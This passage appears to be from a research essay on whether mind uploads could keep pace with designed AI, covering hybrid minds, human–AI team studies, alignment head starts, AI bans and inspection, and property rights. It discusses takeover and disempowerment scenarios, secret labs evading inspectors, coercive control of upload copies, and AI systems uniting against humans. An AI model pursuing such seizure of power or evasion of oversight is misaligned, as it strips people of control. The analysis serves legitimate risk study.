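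Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match the speed of machines will probably have to give up their biological core. An upload has already done so and can run its core faster. Running the core at five times human speed raises the limit on its overall speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold. Giving the core less work also helps. A core that does 0.5 per cent of the work allows a 200-fold speed-up even at human speed. An employer with thousands of contracts to check could also run many hybrids side by side and care little how long each contract took. The limit matters most in a race, such as a war or a bidding contest, where the slower side loses.

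Cost may be the greater problem. If the core is still a whole brain and pauses whenever the modules are working, its 5 hours cost $200,000 at Binder's price. The other 95 hours, done by an AI instance at $32 an hour, cost about $3,000. The hybrid is nearly 20 times cheaper than an upload working alone, but the core accounts for more than 98 per cent of the hybrid's cost. If designed AI could do all 100 hours, the job would cost $3,200, about 1.6 per cent of what the hybrid costs.

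### Reasons to keep the core

These calculations treat the core as a worker, but for the upload, the core is the person who is supposed to benefit. Someone who adds modules to go on living gains nothing from a faster mind that no longer contains her. She can accept the 20-fold limit if she lives on savings, but she may not be able to if she has to earn her running costs by competing with rivals who have dropped their cores.

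The core might also supply the hybrid's goals. Choosing goals takes little time, so a core that did only this would hardly slow the modules down. But the less often it acts, the more it depends on the modules' reports of what has happened and which choices are open. A core that spends an hour reviewing 1,000 hours of work will mostly see summaries the modules have written.

A third reason is legal. If only minds with a human core could sign contracts or own property, the core would be worth keeping even if it did no useful thinking. Firms would then have a motive to keep the smallest core the law accepted and to consult it as rarely as possible.

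The core could also be worth keeping if it had better judgement than the modules. The closest evidence on this comes from people working with AI.

### What human–AI teams show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. Teams outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

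Two of the tasks illustrate this. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

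Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error also overlaps with the earlier one, so it does not show that teams are getting worse. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which favours hybrids that divide the work over hybrids in which the core reviews everything.

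Some of the losses may come from inexperience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Teamwork was somewhat better in the experiments that did, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also received this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

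Practice cannot help forever if the AI keeps improving. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and its human partner overrules it in 20, correcting 12 mistakes and spoiling 8 good answers. The team gets 74 right. Later the AI is right in 98. The partner, now more cautious, overrules it only five times, but corrects one mistake and spoils four good answers, so the team gets 95 right, three fewer than the AI would alone.

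Chess suggests that human help can be valuable to a machine for some years and then stop being so. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player consulted a machine. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were skilled at using their programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, which allows computer help, nearly every game is now a draw, partly because good play on both sides leads to one. This evidence comes from tournaments, not controlled experiments.

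However, chess has a fixed goal, so we can't learn from it whether a human core is worth keeping to choose goals. Teams are also only a loose guide to joined minds, because a person in an experiment sees the AI's answer on a screen, often for less than an hour in total. The core of a hybrid could spend years with its module and might feel the module's uncertainty as its own doubt, which could make it better at knowing when to object. Or it might be worse at this, if it could no longer tell the module's suggestions from its own thoughts. Engineers could try many ways of connecting the two and copy whichever worked best, which no employer can do with a human team, but they would presumably also test a version without the core.

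### Several uploads in one mind

Uploads could avoid designed modules by merging with each other. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist who merges with a physicist and notices a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also solve problems of trust, since two minds that have become one cannot cheat each other.

Linking minds might answer Hanson's objection to Shulman's superorganisms, which is that copies who have specialised in patents, divorces and tax cannot pool what they have learned. Copies of one person would start with the same way of representing things, so linking them should be easier than linking strangers. But every brain in a coalescence would still cost money, and pooling knowledge would not make emulated tissue cheaper than designed AI.

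Many people would refuse to merge. They would have to expose their own secrets and those others had confided to them. An enemy could send a deliberately flawed mind to join a rival group. Two communists might merge to promote their cause and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Legislators might also ban merging, if only because workers who merged could put pressure on everyone else to do the same.

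But under strong competition, the people who refused might not matter much. Sotala and Valpola argue that uploads who don't mind losing their separate identities could merge, do better work and make more copies of themselves, until much of the population no longer cared about remaining individuals. In their most extreme case, minds trade memories and skills so freely that only their basic goals distinguish them. A mind that wanted only to multiply would then have an advantage over one that also wanted to protect a particular landmark.

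That outcome requires people to copy part of a brain without copying its preferences, which Sotala and Valpola list as an open question. Hanson suspected that a mind's values are mixed up with its skills and habits. If he is right, an upload that took in a stranger's knowledge of tax law would also take in some of the stranger's values.

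## Could uploads build designed AI safely, or agree not to build it?

Uploads that cannot match designed AI by improving themselves or joining with it could still try to control whether and how it is built. They might work on alignment, making a designed AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, or agree that nobody will build such AI. In a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that whole brain emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AI as capable as themselves, uploaded researchers can do it faster. An upload civilisation will therefore eventually build designed AI, unless research somehow stops permanently.

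She named four outcomes that would last once reached: a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarian rule and human extinction. The list does not include a free society that has given up AI research. She thought that passing through a world of uploads would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that uploads would not make AI obsolete, but that mature AI would leave uploads useful only for preserving particular people. Somebody would still have something to gain from designed AI no matter how well uploads did.

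### What a head start is worth

Uploads might do better at alignment mainly because they would have more time. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the first group with uploads had the same lead and ran its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before facing a rival. Bostrom's example was a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed, which gives 50,000 subjective years. Binder expects uploads on present hardware to run at no more than five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into at most 20 subjective years.

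| Lead over the nearest rival | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 83 years | 8,300 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

Hanson expected competing emulation companies to be no more than about a year apart. If so, uploads running at Binder's speed would give the leading company a lead of at most about five subjective years. That is enough for one serious research programme but leaves little time to start again if it fails.

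The leader could also copy its most trusted researchers and divide the problem among them. Copies help less than extra years when each step depends on the last, and copies of one person are likely to overlook the same things. Salamon suggested that an organiser could also restart a researcher from the same saved state, test them repeatedly and give each copy a narrow role, so that the group behaved more predictably than any individual. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and accepted that moral objections might rule out the approach.

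She also thought uploads might be more cautious than biological people. They could live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose, and they would already have seen technology transform the world once. But competition might favour uploads that don't mind deletion, and it is less clear that those uploads would be careful with everyone else's future.

Her last argument concerns faster computers. Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because better hardware lets people build powerful AI with less skill and understanding. Uploads would speed up along with the chips they run on, so computers would not seem to them to get any faster. A month-long training run would last five subjective months for researchers running at five times human speed, giving them more time to notice that something is going wrong. But the uploads' own speedup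 would offset only faster chips. A developer who bought ten times as many chips, or found a better training method, would still speed up relative to the people watching.

### Faster research on both sides

Uploads would speed up both the work that makes AI powerful and the work that makes it safe. Suppose building designed AI takes C subjective years of research, making it safe takes S, and teams work on both at once. If uploads run at v times human speed, an unsafe AI is ready after C/v calendar years and a safe one after S/v, so speed alone does not change which comes first.

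A lead can change the outcome, provided that the leader is willing to wait. If a rival gets uploads L years later and ignores safety, it has an unsafe AI after L + C/v years. The leader finishes a safe one before that only if

L > (S − C) / v

If a working AI takes 10 years of research and a safe one takes 15, the leader needs a head start of one year at five times human speed, or less than two days at 1,000 times. Speed therefore helps whoever gets uploads first, because they gain their lead while rivals are still working at human speed. Later leads would probably be much shorter, since rivals with their own uploads could catch up faster too. The formula also assumes that rivals have no other route to designed AI while they wait, which is doubtful if their existing AI systems are close.

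Research also involves waiting for experiments, which faster minds cannot speed up. Uploads would therefore speed up alignment research more than capability research if alignment depended mostly on thinking and capabilities mostly on large training runs. But much current alignment work also consists of experiments on large models, so the advantage may be small.

Researchers may also change during a long research programme. Hanson suggested in 1994 that fast, cheap copying might once again make the evolution of human values a powerful force. Even a team shielded from competition would change over 4,000 subjective years, which is nearly as long as recorded history. If minds grow inflexible after a century or two, the work would span 20 to 40 successive careers. The organisers could replace each generation with fresh copies of the original researchers, who would have the first team's values.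 But the copies would have to learn everything their predecessors had discovered from people whose outlook had drifted. A programme of twenty years at five times human speed would carry far less of this risk, but it would also allow far less research.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the same two possibilities for other global threats, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. Fast minds might find solutions before these threats became unmanageable, or they might create new risks.

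### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Bostrom pointed out that getting uploads first means facing two dangerous changes. The world has to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of designed AI. Let d be the risk of catastrophe if designed AI comes directly, u the risk from the upload transition, and q the risk from the later AI transition, given that the world survived the earlier one. The total risk on the upload route is u + (1 − u)q, so the detour is worth taking only if

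q < (d − u) / (1 − u)

If building designed AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk and the upload transition carries a 10 per cent risk, the later AI step must carry less than about 11 per cent for the upload route to be safer overall. Uploads would have to cut the risk of designed AI nearly in half just to offset the risk they added. The table shows how this threshold changes, using illustrative percentages rather than estimates of the real risks.

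| Risk from the upload transition | Direct AI risk 10% | Direct AI risk 20% | Direct AI risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | later AI risk must be below 5% | below 16% | below 47% |
| 10% | never worth it | below 11% | below 44% |
| 15% | never worth it | below 6% | below 41% |

For someone who thinks that building AI directly has an even chance of ending in catastrophe, the upload route is worth taking even if uploads make only a small difference. Bostrom therefore concluded that this route should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the change to AI.

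He did think the later step would be safer than building AI directly. Fast, numerous uploads would be closer to the new AI in ability, which should make it easier to control, but he gave this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Uploads copied from exceptionally able people would help more, and so would a long lead.

The size of u is harder to judge. *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists three supposed advantages of uploads over AI and the doubts about each. People understand human abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI, but have much less idea how a modified upload would behave. Uploads might inherit human values, but this could require a more accurate emulation than doing a job does, and humans are often not very nice. Uploads might also bring slower change, since they would be faster and more numerous than humans but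 not much cleverer. The summary's notes question this because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. One such reason could be that an almost-correct brain model may be useless, while a correct one can do a whole job.

An attempt to get uploads first might instead produce brain-like AI. Bostrom considered this a reason against promoting emulation, because such AI would not have human motives by default. If the risks stay at 20 per cent for direct AI and 10 per cent for the upload transition, and uploads cut the later AI risk to 5 per cent, the upload route carries a total risk of 14.5 per cent. If brain-like AI carries a 40 per cent risk, promoting emulation becomes riskier than building AI directly once the chance of getting brain-like AI first exceeds about 22 per cent. These figures are also invented, but many people who worry about AI would put that chance well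 above 22 per cent.

Promoting emulation can also fail because extra money changes which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time, with AI slightly ahead. Bostrom saw one advantage in emulation here. It would give more warning because it requires scanning facilities and years of neural modelling, while a conceptual breakthrough in AI could come unexpectedly.

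### Running alignment researchers faster

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has described a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discusses it with Sandberg and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The plan's aim is to run alignment researchers faster instead of making each one more productive. The host compares this with OpenAI's former plan to build an automated alignment scientist, and notes that people might have better grounds to trust an upload than a language model.

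The plan would swell preserved brain tissue 11-fold in each direction so that the synapses would be visible under ordinary light. A human brain and spinal cord would fill about 1.9 cubic metres after swelling. Imaging that volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-ray machines might do the work for about $3 billion, but they could not distinguish the many proteins in the cell membranes that determine how a neuron responds. X-ray imaging would therefore work only if software could infer those proteins from the shapes of the cells. One participant estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the proteins would be an obstacle.

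Dalrymple expects less from the plan than its title suggests. He wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of probably could not learn or form memories. They might still be useful if a hard problem can be divided into many small pieces, each solved by a mind that knows nothing of the other pieces, but he was very unsure whether that is possible. Even if uploads could learn fully, he did not think they would "save the world", which is partly why he stopped pursuing them.

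His readers considered an upload of a gold medallist, made just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, with synapses that cannot change. The upload might well pass the exam, because the medallist did most of the learning in the months beforehand. But alignment is an unsolved problem, and researchers have to build new ideas on ideas they had last week. Without that ability, an upload of a great physicist would still know a lot of physics but could not write the papers the original would have written next. One reader added that GPT-4 could already do much of what a mind without lasting memory can do. AI has improved greatly since that exchange in 2023, so uploads that cannot learn would now add even less.

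They also disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One thought that a community of ordinary researchers with a hundred years could solve alignment if it is solvable at all. Another expected the same community to choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the century. The disagreement depends on whether researchers can recognise a mistake before it becomes fatal. Bridge engineers can learn from bridges that fall down. But a flawed alignment method might work on every weak AI and fail on the first very powerful one. In that case, extra decades of work on weak AIs would make researchers more confident in the method without revealing the flaw.

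People would also have to use a sound method for it to help. One sceptic observed that not building powerful AI is already a completely effective safety strategy, and that the world is not following it. If uploads discovered a safe method that was slower or more expensive than the unsafe one, rivals could ignore that too.

A more modest proposal is to keep uploads involved in ordinary AI development, where they could answer questions about human preferences more cheaply than biological people. Demand for AI might also be lower if uploads did much of the world's work. Both benefits depend on uploads being cheap, and the lower demand would not restrain AI research for long in a fast-growing economy. If uploads reduced AI research from 1 per cent of the economy to 0.1 per cent, and the economy doubled every month, spending on AI research would return to its former level in just over three months.

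### Binder's objections

Binder thinks that AI will arrive first and that early uploads would be too slow and expensive to matter during the transition to superintelligence. He also has objections that would apply even without those problems.

He doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than a designed AI. Researchers can examine the internal states of language models in far more detail than those of a person, and by then they will have put much more effort into designing and testing the models. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect one would face circumstances no human has lived in, and nobody knows whether an honest person would stay honest in them. This objection is strong for a newly made upload but weaker for one that testers have observed for subjective years, although observing it for that long would use up some of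 the lead.

Binder also considers whether researchers could align designed AI by studying an upload as a reference specimen of human values. He notes that language models have already learned a great deal about human morality from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without scanning and destroying their brains. Values also differ between people, so one upload might not be representative. An upload could add a record of how a person's views change over many years of reflection, but long-term change is the hardest aspect of a brain to emulate, speed up and check.

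Another possibility is to enhance a trusted upload until it is superintelligent. This would work only if everyone else stopped improving designed AI, even though designed AI would be better than uploads and easier to improve. Binder therefore thinks emulation helps most under a worldwide moratorium.

His calculation of the benefit treats the moratorium as having a constant chance h of collapsing in any month. If uploads take T months to build and extra funding saves Δ months, the money matters only if the moratorium collapses in exactly the period saved. The chance of that is about

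hΔ × e^(−hT)

which is greatest when the moratorium's average length equals T. Binder estimates that $100 million spent before AI reaches human level would save about 0.3 months out of 12. Even in the best case, this raises the chance of finishing in time by only 0.9 percentage points. He puts the chance of a world in which uploads are useful and such a moratorium exists at about 1 per cent.

The same model can show how long the moratorium itself would have to last. If it lasts M years on average, the chance that it survives for t years is e^(−t/M).

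| What has to happen before the moratorium ends | Years needed | Chance if it lasts 5 years on average | Chance if it lasts 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upload, with very advanced AI doing the research | 1 | 82% | 95% |
| The same, then 10 subjective years of safety research at 5 times human speed | 3 | 55% | 86% |
| First upload without such AI, by Schons's optimistic date | about 20 | 2% | 37% |

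The short timetables require AI powerful enough to do most of an emulation project's thinking, which is the kind of AI the moratorium is supposed to prevent. If governments stop AI development earlier, while AI is still weak, the moratorium has to last for decades before there are any uploads to do the research. A moratorium would help most if it stopped AI at a level that was useful to neuroscientists but not yet dangerous, and nobody knows whether such a level exists.

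### What a lasting ban would have to stop

Uploads that did not trust themselves to align designed AI could try to ban it. They would also have a good personal reason to, since designed AI would take their jobs. Hardware owners would have reason to oppose a ban if they could earn more by running AI on their hardware than by renting it to uploads. Countries that had few uploads and hoped to overtake those with many would also have reason to oppose it.

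The ban would have to define what it prohibited. Hanson expected software to take over an upload economy one task at a time, without any single invention that could be called general AI. Regulators would therefore have to decide how many tasks a program could perform before it became illegal, and firms would build programs right up to that limit.

Inspectors would also have to find out what computers were doing, because counting chips would not reveal a violation. The tens of thousands of chips that run one upload could instead train a designed AI. A hidden laboratory would need little besides hardware, because its researchers could be uploads. But uploads might welcome inspections, since a private server could also hold stolen copies of them doing forced labour.

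Inspection is harder if uploads run faster than their inspectors. Between monthly visits, a secret team of uploads would have five subjective months at five times human speed and 83 years at 1,000 times. To limit the faster team to one subjective month, inspectors would have to return about every 43 minutes. The inspectors could also be uploads, running as fast as the people they watched, so that both sides would experience the same time between visits. Inspection would still depend on every computer owner letting them in.

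A ban on designed AI may also fail sooner if uploads think faster. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance per subjective year that somebody successfully breaks it. The ban then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 subjective years, which is 200 calendar years at five times human speed but only one year at 1,000 times. If breaking the ban requires new factories or data centres, however, the offender has to wait for construction, and the risk depends more on calendar time.

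In a hypothetical case, ten groups each expect a tenth of the future's resources if the ban holds. A group that breaks it has a 60 per cent chance of building an obedient AI and taking everything, and a 40 per cent chance of ruining everyone. If a group values everything ten times as much as a tenth, it will break the ban, because a 60 per cent chance of everything is worth six times as much to it as a secure tenth. But few people value resources that way. Bostrom remarked that most people would prefer the certainty of owning a single star to a tiny chance of owning a whole galaxy. A group that considers a secure tenth 90 per cent as good as everything does better by keeping the ban, as long as it trusts the others. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that another group will break the ban and leave it with nothing, it does better by breaking the ban itself.

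Uploads have some advantages in building that trust. If a few lineages did most of the work, fewer parties would have to agree, and they could negotiate quickly through copies. Shulman thought that uploaded inspectors could protect a treaty partner's secrets by returning to a state saved before the inspection. Bostrom suggested that some digital minds might be able to bind themselves irrevocably to a course of action and prove it. That would make promises credible, but it would also reward whoever committed first. A group could bind itself to reject any treaty that gave it less than 99 per cent of the gains, so the others would have to accept the remainder or get nothing. Designed AI could probably prove its commitments more easily than an upload could, because nobody can read an upload's motives from its synapses.

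Uneven growth would strain any agreement. A treaty that divided power fairly in January could look very unfair by June if one side's economy had doubled five times and the other's only three, because the first would have grown fourfold relative to the second. A lasting ban would therefore need a way to revise its terms and enforce them against the strongest member, which comes close to requiring a singleton.

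Governments would probably find a ban easier to enforce on today's AI companies than on an upload civilisation. Only a few organisations can train the most advanced systems, the training requires enormous data centres, and the researchers think at human speed. If uploads became cheap, many more groups could afford a research team, and each team could run fast enough to do years of work while governments were still debating a treaty.

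## Could law and property protect uploads?

The law could protect uploads' wages by keeping designed AI out of certain jobs or by limiting how many AI systems may run. It could also protect uploads' property, so that they could live on investments after losing their wages. Property is probably easier to defend, but protecting it helps only uploads that own something when the jobs disappear.

### Reserved jobs and private wealth

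A law reserving jobs for human minds would be harder to enforce than uploads' property rights. Suppose only human minds, biological or uploaded, may give legal advice. A client who pays an uploaded lawyer $200 an hour could secretly get the same work from a designed AI for $32. The client and the AI's owner both gain, so neither will report it, and inspectors have to find the offence themselves. The temptation grows as AI gets cheaper. When somebody empties an upload's bank account, the victim complains and a court can check the records.

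Reserved jobs are also vulnerable to foreign competition. Unless every country adopted the same limits, clients could buy their legal work abroad. An upload could reduce the risk to its property by investing in several countries.

A government could combine the two protections by using licences to limit the number of AIs and giving them to uploads, who could rent the licences to AI companies and live on the fees. But the licences would lose their value if the government issued too many or stopped checking for unlicensed systems.

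Current law tends to favour machines over workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that employing humans involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib expected many people to want a minimum wage for uploads too, and concluded that employers would build other machines instead. Uploads given the rights of human workers could therefore lose jobs, even if those rights made their savings safer.

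### Why people rarely rob retirees

Hanson bases his hopes for biological humans on how people treat retirees. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson argues that people refrain from killing retirees and taking their savings partly because they have social ties to them, and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Retiring Humans* describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought that only other people's empathy kept them safe, which he considered a common failure to see the economic reasons for respecting property.

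Hanson's post *Prefer Law to Values* also extends the argument to AIs far more capable than people. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care more about whether its people obeyed the law than about how they answered a survey on values. Hanson thinks humans could live well among such AIs if the same law governed the AIs' disputes with humans and disputes among themselves, because the AIs would lose their own protection if they abandoned it.

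Uploads would have similar interests. Hanson expects them to retire to slower speeds after a subjective century, and he told Klein that both they and biological humans would "care greatly" about what followed the emulation era. Working uploads would also have a selfish reason to protect retirees, since they would expect to retire themselves. Designed AI might not expect to retire, because its owners could replace an old version with a new one. The alliance between workers and retirees could therefore end when AI took over the work.

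Uploads might be able to retire cheaply. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours. If computation is the main expense, an upload that works at 1,000 times human speed and then retires to human speed would cost a thousandth as much to run. If its investments doubled every month, savings equal to one month of the new cost, or about 44 minutes of the old cost, would pay for its retirement indefinitely. On Binder's hardware, where memory is the main expense, slowing down would save much less.

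History gives mixed support to the hope that law and property could protect uploads. One commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. Another replied that foragers survived mainly where farmers could not easily reach them or did not want their land. Retired uploads would be in a worse position, because they would occupy computer hardware that AI could use.

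### Millions of Alices

Shulman thought property would be in danger well before designed AI arrived. In his 2008 essay "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialising in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of a programmer named Bob do the work more cheaply, the Alices can no longer pay rent, and Google is about to switch them off.

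Shulman asked whether millions of closely related minds would accept this peacefully or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Other uploads that expected the same fate might join them. He argued that political and military power often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal title. Owners would therefore probably lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make uploads obey. But anyone with such a method could also use obedient uploads to create a singleton.

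Hanson replied that people with an ordinary range of personalities have lived with mass slavery, starvation and vast inequality, mostly in societies that were not totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Lenders could build devices into the hardware to track and disable it. They could introduce better workers slowly, so that fewer copies lost their places at once, and train each clan in several skills, so that one new programming language would not make the whole clan obsolete. Other copies of the same person could own the hardware and do the evicting. If uploads had enough bargaining power, lenders might have to promise them a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow virtual world.

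Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but took this as evidence that powerful control over uploads was possible. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record for past violence were nowhere near enough to create a world dictatorship.

Hanson's methods suit an economy where one group of uploads replaces another. If designed AI became cheaper at almost everything, most clans would quickly become obsolete, and training them in several skills would not help. Millions of displaced uploads might then threaten richer uploads' savings before any AI did. Promising everyone a slow retirement looks like the best defence, because owners could afford it while the economy was growing fast and would have a lot to lose in a revolt.

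### Free uploads or safe humans?

Caplan doubted the retiree argument that biological humans would be protected. He assumed that each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, and calculated a risk of about 40 per cent per calendar year, which requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18 per cent. At five times human speed, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what might happen after the era.

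Caplan predicted that most uploads would in effect be slaves, which would remove this threat to humans but leave the uploads owning nothing. He said an owner could control them by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and recording the best they can do. Every later copy would have to match that performance or suffer pain.

Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that Nazi and Soviet slaves were not very productive. Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly under threat of death. Peter McCluskey, a reader, argued that an owner who checked on an upload once a day would leave it unsupervised for three or four of its own years between checks. He questioned what would stop uploads from starting companies and growing rich before humans reacted.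 Owners could use other uploads as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

If Caplan is right that most uploads would be slaves, property would do little to protect them. Slaves cannot save, so they would have nothing to retire on when designed AI replaced them.

### How a share shrinks

Like a retired human, an upload that lives on investments can grow richer while its share of total wealth falls. Suppose its assets grow by a factor of G each time the economy doubles, it spends a fraction s of them, and taxes take a fraction t. After n doublings,

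fraction of original share kept = [(1 − s) × (1 − t) × G/2]^n

If its assets grow as fast as the economy, G is 2. The figures for tax, returns and theft below are illustrative.

| In each doubling of the economy | Share kept after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 1% | 90% | 82% |
| Spends 10% | 35% | 12% |
| Spends 1%, pays 5% in tax | 54% | 29% |
| Spends 1%, assets grow 1.8-fold instead of twofold | 32% | 10% |
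| Spends 1%, has a 2% chance of losing everything | 74% on average | 55% on average |
| Spends 1%, with the tax, poorer returns and risk of theft together | 15% on average | 2.4% on average |

Poor returns do more damage here than the tax or the risk of theft, and AI investors might well earn better returns. Even with both the tax and poor returns, an upload that escaped theft would be about 37,000 times richer after 20 doublings. It would have lost influence, but it could still afford to live if its running cost had not risen as fast as its wealth.

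How an upload's running cost changes matters more than how thrifty the upload is. Suppose it spends a tenth of its assets on running itself while the economy first doubles, and its assets otherwise grow with the economy. If its running cost then stays the same, it spends a smaller fraction of its assets during each doubling and keeps at least 80 per cent of its original share of total wealth forever. If the cost doubles whenever the economy does, the upload has nothing left after ten doublings.

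Cheaper chips would lower the cost of running an upload, while competition for energy and land could raise it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson observed that rich neighbours are more of a problem when they want the same scarce things, such as a house with a sea view. Uploads and designed AI both need chips and electricity, so this problem could be worse for uploads than for biological humans. An upload could reduce the risk by owning its hardware and a long-term supply of power.

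### Who ends up owning the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become extremely unequal after full automation, even if nobody steals anything. Until now, building more machines has made workers more valuable and each extra machine less valuable, which has limited how far the owners of capital can pull ahead. Once machines can replace workers completely, this limit disappears. Unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything eventually belongs to those who were rich at the transition or their heirs, especially those who save the most and earn the best returns.

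Most people would start that process with little. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Many of the others hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to automated production. The best returns may also come from private companies that small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

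Their argument applies to uploads almost unchanged. Someone who sold a house to pay for a scan could arrive with nothing, while a rich person could keep a fortune indefinitely, because an upload need not die and leave it to careless heirs. Uploads could also save exceptionally well, since they would pay only for storage while paused. A few patient uploads might therefore keep a large share of wealth even if most lost theirs.

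In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero and the case for a global capital tax. Albrecht separates questions that the original essay conflates, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear is especially important for uploads, because an upload that owns chips and spends all the rent from them, saving nothing to replace them, will eventually have no hardware to run on.

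Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would preserve people's influence. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and states rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. People might keep a comfortable income while losing their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI would outbid them for land and energy.

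During an emulation era, governments would need uploads as workers, so uploads would have bargaining power that biological humans lacked. Uploads would lose that power when AI took their jobs. They would also be easier to cut off than biological humans, who can grow food, because an upload stops when somebody turns off its computer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Uploads that saw their position weakening might resist, and those that ran faster than biological humans would have more time to organise. But they would have to start resisting while their work still mattered, when most might not yet feel threatened.

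### Giving AI something to lose

Guive Assadi, a writer on AI, offers a newer version of the retiree argument in which AI systems would own property. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, he argues that they would then depend on the property system, so they would avoid robbing humans because that would undermine it. *The case for AI property rights* compares humans with Alaska, whose residents, businesses and state government own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, but nobody would then feel that their own property was safe. Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921.

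A simple model shows when this deterrent works. Suppose uploads own a fraction u of all wealth, and confiscating it would frighten investors enough to reduce total wealth by a fraction d. If everyone else robs the uploads, the robbers' wealth goes from 1 − u to 1 − d, so they gain only if u is greater than d. If d is 5 per cent, they would gain by robbing uploads that own 20 per cent of all wealth but lose by robbing uploads that own 2 per cent. Uploads might therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrinks.

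However, d could be very small if every AI were sure that it would not be next. A commenter on *Retiring Humans* thought that robots could easily unite against humans because it is obvious who belongs to which group. Uploads would make this less obvious, since they are software with human origins, and hybrid minds would make it less obvious still. But AI could instead unite against minds that no longer do useful work, which would include retired uploads.

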